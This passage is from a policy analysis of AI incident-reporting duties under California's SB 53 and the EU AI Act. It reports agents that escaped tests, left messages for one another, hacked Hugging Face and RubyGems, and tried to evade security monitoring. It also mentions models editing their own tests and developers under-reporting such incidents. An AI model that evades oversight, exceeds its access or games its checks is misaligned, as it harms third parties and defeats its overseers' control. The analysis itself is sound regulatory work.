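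Under EU rules, this case is a near miss because the model has not attacked an outside system or copied out its weights. The guidelines do not settle whether developers must report near misses. Herbosch argues that they should when a near miss indicates a material increase in the model's systemic risk, but that standard would raise the same difficulty as California's fourth category.

**An attack by an unreleased model.** California's SB 53 covers frontier models whether or not the developer has released them. This attack falls outside the reporting duty because it injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. That could change if the model deceived the developer.

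In the EU, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the model that led the attack was unreleased. Some legal writers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development, but this would not cover a model the developer never meant to sell. If a released model had joined the attack, it could have triggered the duty to report, because the definition includes incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. Herbosch adds that the report would then have to cover the unreleased model too, because an account that left out the model mainly responsible for the attack would hardly be "relevant information".

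The third event would also become reportable in California if the attack delayed a hospital operation and the patient died, even though the developer's mistake and the model's behaviour would be the same. A harm-based definition thus makes the duty depend on consequences that the developer may be the last to hear about, because hospitals do not usually know which AI model disrupted their software or whom to tell.

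### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

Under SB 53 the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The delay that matters to the public is the whole period from the incident to the report:

total delay = time to discovery + time from discovery to report

Because the 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that monitors its models less can lawfully report later, and one that never checks may never have to report. If two developers' models cause a reportable incident on the same day, a developer that monitors continuously and discovers it within the hour must report by day 15. If the other reviews its logs only every few months and discovers the incident after 80 days, it has until day 95 and also saves the cost of continuous monitoring.

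A shorter deadline mostly affects the developer that already monitors well. If California cut the period to 48 hours, the first developer would have to report on day 2 instead of day 15, or 87 percent sooner. The second would report on day 82 instead of day 95, only 14 percent sooner.

The California form requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so it does not separate delay in noticing an incident from delay in reporting it. A developer that noticed an incident at once and illegally held its report for 95 days would enter the same date as one that noticed on day 80 and reported on day 95. Cal OES could fix much of this by asking when the first automatic alert occurred and when an employee first read it.

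Even the word "discovering" leaves room for delay. A developer might count from the first alert, from when an engineer understands what happened, or from when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. Under the last reading, a company could postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. OpenAI has apologised to Australia for waiting until it finished its own inquiry to share preliminary findings about a breach there.

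The reporting period could instead start when the incident occurs, but a careful developer would break the law if it found a well-hidden intrusion after the deadline. A fairer rule would start the period when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident. The regulator would then need a standard for reasonable monitoring, which none of the three state laws sets.

When the report arrives, it may contain too little to act on. The following would probably satisfy SB 53's requirement for a short and plain description: "A model in internal use evaded our controls and gained access to a third party's computers. A person was injured as a result. We have contained the model." Cal OES could not tell from this whether customers are using a model with the same flaw, whether other developers use the same vulnerable software, or how the company knows it has contained the model.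 The right response might depend on each of these facts.

The phrase "short and plain statement" also appears in the American federal rules for starting a lawsuit. It works well there because the two sides later exchange documents and question witnesses. SB 53 has no such stage. LawAI points out that a developer may amend its report if it learns more, but the law does not authorise Cal OES to require a follow-up.

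A short first report is still a good idea. A company that has to write within a day or two will not know the cause, and demanding a full explanation would encourage it to wait or guess. The Code of Practice handles this better by asking for basic facts first and an analysis of the cause later.

### Proposals to widen the duty

LawAI proposes that California replace most of its harm thresholds with events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report when someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, when a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, and when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. The duty would apply as soon as the event occurs, even if no harm follows. The developer would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed in one of the areas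 of catastrophic risk. Cal OES could add further categories by regulation, so the state would not need a new law each time models failed in a new way.

All three invented events would then be reportable, assuming that "unreleased weights" means weights the developer has not published. To decide whether to report an escape, the developer would only have to establish that the model got past its controls, and would no longer have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

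LawAI's trigger is much clearer than "materially increased catastrophic risk", but applying it would still take some judgment. Models in training often try shortcuts, and one may edit the test that is supposed to check its work. Whether that counts as circumventing a control depends on what the developer meant the test to do, so a regulator would still have to publish examples.

LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model, so a frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), including those still in training. SB 53 requires a report only for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and merely encourages one for smaller models. A model halfway through training may not have reached that threshold yet, and a dangerous future model might never reach it, because better training methods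 will probably let developers build more capable models with less computing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends the law's limited scope, makes a similar point that a fixed threshold can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture.

Neither version covers incidents caused by a model from a company that has never trained a frontier model, or by a freely available model that someone else has downloaded. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting of incidents involving such models and AI agents. A duty on frontier developers is poorly suited to these incidents, since the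 original developer may not know what others do with a downloaded copy.

To cover near misses, LawAI suggests requiring developers to report any incident that, *in their own opinion*, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This avoids punishing a company for failing to guess what the state considers important, but it is hard to enforce because the state would have to prove what the company believed at the time. Enforcement would therefore have to rely mostly on the observable triggers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, also recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

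Finally, LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This addresses the second developer in the earlier example more directly than any deadline could, because reading the logs only every few months might itself break the law. It would also reduce the disadvantage that a pure disclosure duty creates for developers who look for incidents.

OpenAI has asked for a monitoring duty that also focuses on detection but covers fewer incidents than LawAI's proposal. Engadget reported that developers would have to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The duty would not cover theft of the developer's own weights, and it might not cover an attack that disabled a company's servers without exposing confidential information. A duty to monitor also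 does not by itself require developers to report what they find.

California has moved towards widening its definition of critical safety incidents but has not yet changed the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed state agencies to recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November, including a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those developers had recently disclosed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of stronger regulation had called for a lower reporting threshold.

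California published its recommendations on 18 November. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists expanded incident reporting among them. The recommendations would also cut the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider definition of a reportable incident matters far more than the shorter deadline, which has no effect on events that developers don't have to report.

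### Over-reporting, cost and security

A wide definition could leave the regulator with too many trivial reports. Suppose a developer runs a million automated test sessions a month, and the model gets around some restriction in one of every 2,000. That makes 500 reports a month. If a specialist needs two hours for each, reading them takes 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people for a single developer. The regulator could easily miss a serious escape among hundreds of trivial reports, which might help a developer that wanted to hide one.

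This is a good objection to requiring an individual report for every circumvention, but it doesn't justify waiting for an injury. The law could require an individual report only when a model reaches a system it had no permission to use, and a monthly count of the rest. If five of the 500 circumventions went that far, the regulator would receive five full reports and a count of the other 495. The regulator would need the power to inspect the counted cases, or developers would have an incentive to classify serious events as minor.

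Reason Foundation gives a more general reason for caution, which is that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour and SB 53 is supposed to produce the information legislators can use to develop better rules. Legislators would be unwise to fix a long list of incidents in law before anyone knows which of them predict serious harm. But a law that excludes almost every incident short of a catastrophe will produce very little of that information. Letting Cal OES revise the list seems a better response to this uncertainty than keeping it nearly empty.

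Writing a report about a known incident should be cheap compared with training a frontier model, but complying with a law that requires monitoring is more expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also quotes an executive, Darren Kimura, who warned that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb such costs. OpenAI may therefore benefit from the rule it is asking for.

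The motive behind the rule does not make it a bad one. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations already spends heavily on computing, so it can probably afford some monitoring. The concern is stronger if legislators write the richest developer's safeguards into law. Requiring *reasonable* detection procedures would let a smaller firm do less where its models can do less damage.

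Once the reporting duties in all four laws are in force, a single incident that met every definition could require separate reports to Cal OES, New York's new office, two Illinois authorities and the AI Office. SB 53 partly addresses this duplication by letting Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, but so far there is no clear federal reporting duty. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require reports of critical incidents within 24 hours and set a uniform national standard, according to the National Law Review. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Hoefer reports that officials were still designing the process, and the practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

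Every extra recipient also stores another copy of sensitive information. A detailed account of how a model escaped may describe a flaw that attackers could use before anyone repairs it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and tells Cal OES to limit access to reports about internal use. Those rules keep the reports from journalists and from officials who don't need them, but they wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's computers. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES share reports with federal and other state agencies, which would create more copies. It would also let the agency confidentially warn other developers about a vulnerability they share, which could prevent another attack.

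Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the most sensitive details out of the report. They could tell the regulator what happened, which outside systems the model reached and who else is exposed, while keeping the working attack code and full logs on their own servers. LawAI would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. This protects the public only if the regulator can later examine what the developer has kept, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand that material.

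## What did the AI incidents of 2026 reveal about reporting?

The invented attack by an unreleased model closely resembles the real one of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report on 26 August. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and they apparently went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The agents collected passwords and keys, ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets with apparent links to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

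An incident may go unreported because the law does not cover it, the developer has not noticed it, or the developer chooses not to report it. Legislators need to know which of these happened, since a wider legal definition would not lead a developer to report an incident it missed.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | AI Office and California |
|---|---|---|---|
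| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | No known warning | No known warning |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious activity on the internal network to the cybersecurity test, and the test continues | No known warning | No known warning |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of an internal server; they rebuild it and tell the software's maker about a flaw | No known warning | No known warning |
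| 11–13 July | Does not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Finds the intruder and cuts off its access on 13 July | No known warning |
| 16–17 July | Learns of Hugging Face's announcement and contacts the company as a customer whose data might be affected | Announces that an AI agent broke in, but does not know whose | Can read the announcement |
| 19–21 July | Follows up an alert on 19 July, finds its own link to the attack on 20 July, and announces it on 21 July | Learns on 20 July who was responsible | OpenAI informs the Commission before the public; California's first notice has no published date |
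| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | Can read what OpenAI noticed in May and June | Can read the same report |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, observed that nearly everything the public knew about the attack came from the company responsible for it. OpenAI has a motive to play down what it knew, so its admissions about May and June are more credible than its claims of ignorance about July.

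On 27 June the responders found that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board a week later, when the server failed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

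OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked at least twice before the attack, but the right people did not learn what it had found. This makes it harder to apply a rule that starts the reporting period when the developer "discovers" an incident. OpenAI's staff knew about unauthorised internet access around 26 May, eight weeks before the company connected its agents with Hugging Face. Even if California had required developers to report every such escape, as LawAI proposes, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the company had not discovered this one until someone senior understood it.

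An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. In late May, OpenAI could have told a regulator only that some agents had reached the internet while looking for files. A specialist might have asked whether OpenAI had closed the route and whether agents in other tests could use it. An official without that expertise could easily have treated the problem as a minor fault, as OpenAI's own on-call staff in effect did a month later.

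Hugging Face, by contrast, knew about the attack but not the attacker. According to DW, its chief executive said it had suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies solved the case on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

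A regulator could do this kind of matching deliberately by sending the technical traces from an unexplained attack to every frontier developer and asking each one whether any came from its systems. This would take little effort because there are so few frontier developers, and a false denial would be easy to expose if later evidence linked that developer to the attack.

Faster alerts do not guarantee a faster response. After the attack, OpenAI arranged for its researchers and security engineers to be paged automatically when a model does something dangerous, according to the journalists Metz and Stone. California alleges in its lawsuit that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that training continued for another two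 hours before human reviewers stepped in. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, a regulator should ask how long a developer takes to stop a model after the first alert, as well as how long it takes to notice the problem.

### One attack under two laws

California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the state's reading, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the attack even if its monitoring had caught it within a minute.

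For most of the law's categories, the state's reading seems right, since the attack injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the attack fits the category for deceptive models. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies, as Metz and Stone reported. An agent that hides from its developer's monitoring comes close to what the statute describes, but the state would also have had to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's newspaper that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

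In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have notified them by 21 July, about a day after it found the link. That is well within the five days the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach, although the attack was ten days old by then.

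The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for staying silent, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Fear of a fine is therefore a weak explanation for OpenAI's prompt notice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone else would identify its agents if it did not.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required the notice. Herbosch thinks the attack was reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably was not, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

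GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement favours Herbosch's view. OpenAI sold that model in Europe, and the company says one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server while others read private data. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers use. However, some of those safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, are part of the system around the model, so removing them does not make it a different model.

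The AI Office may have had a right to this report only because a commercial model was involved. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, Hugging Face would probably have suffered a similar attack, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it. A company could therefore avoid reports by keeping its commercial models out of its riskiest tests. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and it would be a strange way to run a testing programme, but the law should still close this loophole.

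### Incidents that outsiders traced to OpenAI

On 11 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems noticed at once. It suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. The public did not learn who was responsible until 11 September, when independent researchers published their findings and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

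The researchers had worked from public traces. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the agents had fetched files in much the same way as agents OpenAI had already acknowledged. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out harmless tasks and collect public information. The researchers also found attempts to steal users' credentials but could not tell whether these had worked. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempts, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

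Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, noted that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems of its role. He suggested that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs after the events of July, or had found it and decided not to contact RubyGems. OpenAI's description of the tasks as harmless suggests that staff may instead have known the agents were using the site but not regarded this as an attack. Knowing when an employee first connected the agents with RubyGems would help to decide between these explanations, and only OpenAI can supply that date.

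From 11 September, however, OpenAI could no longer claim ignorance. A week later, Euractiv quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. By then, OpenAI either thought the law did not require a report or had chosen not to send one.

OpenAI had a plausible legal argument for not filing a report. The researchers blamed internal agents, so the company could say that no model on the EU market had taken part. It could also say that a few days without new registrations was not "serious" harm. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it did report the attack on Hugging Face, its most serious known incident. A formal report would still have been useful even though the AI Office had read the news, because the Code would have required OpenAI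 to set out the chain of events and its response, and the Commission could have held the company to what it wrote.

OpenAI's handling of an incident on a German website is stronger evidence of reluctance to disclose. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents turned DseWiki, a site that software developers edit together, into a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues write that OpenAI kept the incident secret while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, which implies that the company knew about it.

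Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of the wiki incident either. When journalists asked about the wiki on 7 September, the Commission did confirm that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but it declined to say when the report had arrived. That report was probably the one about Hugging Face, because Euractiv's account is later and distinguishes the incidents.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the wiki incident, since unwanted edits to a little-known website are hard to describe as serious harm. But the incident would have been important to a regulator in July, when OpenAI's first announcement described an escape during a cybersecurity test. Agents on the wiki had also coordinated with one another and tried to get around their restrictions, starting two months earlier. A regulator that also knew about the wiki and RubyGems would have had reason to ask about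 OpenAI's training and testing in general, not just one test.

In Australia, the complaint was that OpenAI had been slow to share its findings. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also lists access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had chosen to hold back its preliminary findings until its own inquiry was over, and it apologized to Australia for the delay.

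To judge how long OpenAI withheld the information, we also need to know when it discovered the access and when it told the government. Suppose, for illustration, that it told the government in September. If it had discovered the access in late August, most of the delay would have come from poor detection, and the remedy would be better monitoring. If it had discovered the access in June, OpenAI would have chosen nearly all of the delay, and a strict deadline would have helped much more than better monitoring.

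### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The problem at OpenAI was different because agents there had to find a way out. A monitoring system that looks for escape attempts may not flag a model that uses a connection staff left open by accident.

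Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on 9 September, and it reported to the American government that one of its models had filed visa applications on a real website. Outsiders were the first to link OpenAI to the wiki and RubyGems incidents. This is modest evidence that Anthropic was more willing to disclose. But Anthropic's July announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic may also have expected the affected organisations to trace the break-ins anyway.

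The Brussels Times mentions similar cases at Meta and at Moonshot, a Chinese developer, but does not say who discovered them. It mentions none at Google. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has said that every major AI laboratory has identified the problem of models acting against their developers' intentions. If he is right, Google has seen the problem too, though not necessarily a break-in to another company's systems. Google may be missing from the list because it had no such incident, failed to notice one or kept one to itself. A regulator could start by asking Google how much of its testing it monitors.

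The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to its candour, since a developer that monitors few of its tests would find few incidents and appear to have the best record. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The dates on which companies discovered their incidents would be a better guide, because they would show how long each company waited before disclosing them.

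### California's lawsuit

SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, but California could use other laws. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Reuters describes the case as the first that a state has brought over these cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

One of the state's two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Neither claim requires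 the state to prove a critical safety incident took place.

The allegation about misleading statements depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI's technical report supports part of this, since responders saw such a sign on 27 June and the test continued. The report does not show that the people who wrote the company's public statements knew about that sign.

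The complaint also says, according to IBTimes UK's summary, that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators that there were more than 80. If both totals count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of them. The larger figure is OpenAI's own count and does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Many incidents may have been trivial, and one public report may cover several.

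None of the four AI laws requires a developer to announce every loss of control to the public, but OpenAI had promised to go further. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. Two months later, more than 50 incidents were apparently still unpublished. The company may have been reviewing them or may have decided that they did not matter. The state could tell which fairly quickly if OpenAI listed the incidents for it, with the date each was discovered and the reason it was not published.

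OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a challenge all the major laboratories face. This objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misrepresented its own testing to the public.

The financial penalties may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct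 and is seeking a court order to make the company's testing safe. The order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties, since it could change how the company develops every later model.

California also had an unusual connection with OpenAI. Bonta had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. His office said it had been "engaged with this incident since the start". A state without such an agreement might have found out much later, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone in California about the attack.

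The lawsuit may make other developers less willing to publish what they find, because the complaint draws on OpenAI's own findings. If OpenAI had published nothing after its short announcement of 21 July, California might never have learned that staff saw agents on the internet in late May. The state has good reason to use that evidence, but developers now have a reason to say less about the warnings they missed when they investigate future incidents.

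## How does oversight step up, and what can block the next step?

Graduated oversight is a sequence of regulatory steps, from questions to sanctions, each more intrusive than the last. California went from subpoenas to a lawsuit against OpenAI in about two months. The state's SB 53 contains no formal step between receiving an incident report and suing, so the Attorney General had to rely on general powers that he can use against any business. EU law has several intermediate steps.

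The usual argument for stepping up oversight gradually is that most companies cooperate when a regulator asks, so the regulator can save its harshest measures for the few that don't. But the regulator has to know how a company responded to the last step before deciding whether to take the next one, and an AI developer holds much of that information.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of graduated oversight is *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, which presents the steps as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the wide base, where they try to persuade companies to comply. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it cooperates.

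Persuasion works better when the company knows what the regulator could do next. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it, and that companies know this. If the European Commission could only order a model off the market, thousands of businesses would lose a service because of one late document. Officials would almost never give the order, so a developer could safely ignore their letters.

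The strategy is a form of tit for tat in which the regulator cooperates as long as the company does, so it depends on the regulator being able to tell whether the company is cooperating. If the regulator can't, an evasive developer that promptly sends clean but incomplete logs would stay at the bottom of the pyramid, while an honest one with a badly organised archive would move up.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators might grow too close to the companies they supervise. They proposed giving public-interest groups all the information the regulator has and the same right to sue. This would help when an official ignores a known breach, but it wouldn't reveal a failed test that the developer also hid from the official.

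Escalating step by step may also be too slow. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that doing so may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to start near the top. That seems right when a model is attacking other companies' computers, but it is less helpful when a biology test is missing, because the regulator cannot tell whether the situation is urgent until it has seen the results.

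### Closer inspection for past violators

American pollution inspectors visited rarely and fines were small, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) showed that a regulator could get this result by dividing firms into two groups according to their past behaviour. The regulator inspects the good group lightly. When it catches a firm breaking the rules, it moves the firm to a bad group, which faces more inspections and heavier fines. The firm returns to the good group by complying.

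Suppose obeying a rule costs a developer $5 million a year and the largest possible fine is $4 million. Even if the regulator inspected every developer every year and fined every violation, a developer that considered only money would break the rule.

Now suppose the regulator has a 50 percent chance of inspecting a developer in the good group each year. It does not fine a first violation but moves the violator to the bad group, where it inspects every year and fines each violation $4 million. After each clean inspection, the developer has a 25 percent chance of returning to the good group.

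The developer's cheapest plan is to break the rule in the good group and obey it in the bad one. It spends two years on average in the good group and then four in the bad group, so it complies two-thirds of the time. This costs $20 million over six years, or about $3.3 million a year. If it never complied, it would stay in the bad group and pay $4 million a year. The regulator gets this compliance without collecting any fines, although the same maximum fine achieved nothing when the regulator treated every developer the same.

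The maximum fine still limits what the regulator can achieve. In this example, the developer complies in the bad group only if complying costs it less than one and a half times the fine. With California's $1 million maximum, the scheme would work only for duties that cost less than $1.5 million a year.

Harrington's model assumes that an inspection reveals whether the firm is complying. If inspections find only half of all violations, the developer in the example would never comply. A developer that always breaks the rule would pay an average of $2 million a year in fines while in the bad group. After about eight years, the regulator would have mistaken enough undetected violations for compliance to reward it with a move to the good group, where it would stay for about four years. Its fines across both groups would average $1.3 million a year, while obeying the rule in the bad group would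 cost it $2.5 million a year.

### The EU sequence

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a sequence of steps that resembles the pyramid. The table follows Articles 91 to 94 and 101 as the EU adopted them in 2024. The delaying tactics are possibilities, and no developer is known to have used them.

| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it must show | The developer's rights | Ways to delay |
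|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | At any time; the Act also allows a "structured dialogue" before each formal step | Nothing | It may decline to take part | Attend every meeting and promise documents later |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | The legal basis and purpose, but no suspicion of a breach | To know the purpose and deadline; to have trade secrets protected | Ask for clarification or more time; send too many files; leave gaps |
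| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel | Reasons for needing access; it must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states | To receive those reasons and a deadline | Supply missing answers one at a time; dispute the type of access on security grounds |
| Corrective measures, market restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | For an order to reduce risk, a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation | To receive reasons and, unless the case is urgent, at least ten working days to respond | Offer commitments with distant dates; ask a court to suspend the measure |
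| Fine (Article 101) | After a breach of the Act, a failure to answer, a refusal of access or a failure to carry out a measure | That the developer acted intentionally or negligently | To see preliminary findings and respond; to ask the EU's court to cancel or reduce the fine | Dispute the findings; appeal |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order. It can fine a developer for breaking its safety duties without first evaluating a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms. The ceiling is the same for breaking the safety duties, so a developer with something to hide gains little by openly refusing to answer. An incomplete answer is more tempting, because the Commission may not notice what is missing.

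Moving from a request to an evaluation depends partly on what counts as an "insufficient" answer. Suppose the AI Office asks the developer in the biology example for all its test logs and receives half of them, then asks again and receives another quarter. After each partial answer, the developer can argue that the Commission should wait for the rest. The AI Office can avoid this by stating in its first request what a complete answer would contain and treating anything less as insufficient at the deadline.

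It can be harder for the Commission to order a developer to reduce a model's risks. One clause of Article 93 lets the Commission order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order measures to reduce systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a concern, so a developer that delays access to the model also delays the order. The Commission could instead restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not require an evaluation for that, but officials may hesitate to use a harsher measure when they lack the evidence for a milder one.

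Mondaq also describes a stronger power in a different part of the Act, which for certain AI systems lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 and 92 give it no such power over models. The systems covered include those that a developer builds on its own model, so an investigation of a chatbot might bring inspectors into the developer's offices. It would be much harder to use this power to investigate an unreleased research model with no product attached.

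Even modest delays can add up to nearly nine months. Suppose dialogue takes 60 days, the first request 30, an extension another 30 and a second request 30. Negotiations over access then take 45 days, the evaluation takes 60, and the developer has 14 days to respond to the findings. The Commission would reach its order after 269 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the developer might have replaced the model under investigation by the time the Commission finished. The Commission could save time by preparing for an evaluation while it waits for answers, and by investigating how the developer tests all its models as well as how one model performed.

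A developer can also earn lighter treatment before anyone has inspected it. According to Herbosch, the Commission has said it will give developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice "increased trust" and focus on whether they follow the Code. This resembles Harrington's good group, except that a developer enters by signing a promise. The arrangement is sensible if the AI Office checks some signatories thoroughly from the start. Otherwise, signing could be an easy way to postpone scrutiny.

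### The first requests

In late August 2026, within a month of receiving its new powers, the Commission used them to send its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety and security, including how developers protect their models, whether outside experts evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. The other covered copyright and the missing summaries of training data.

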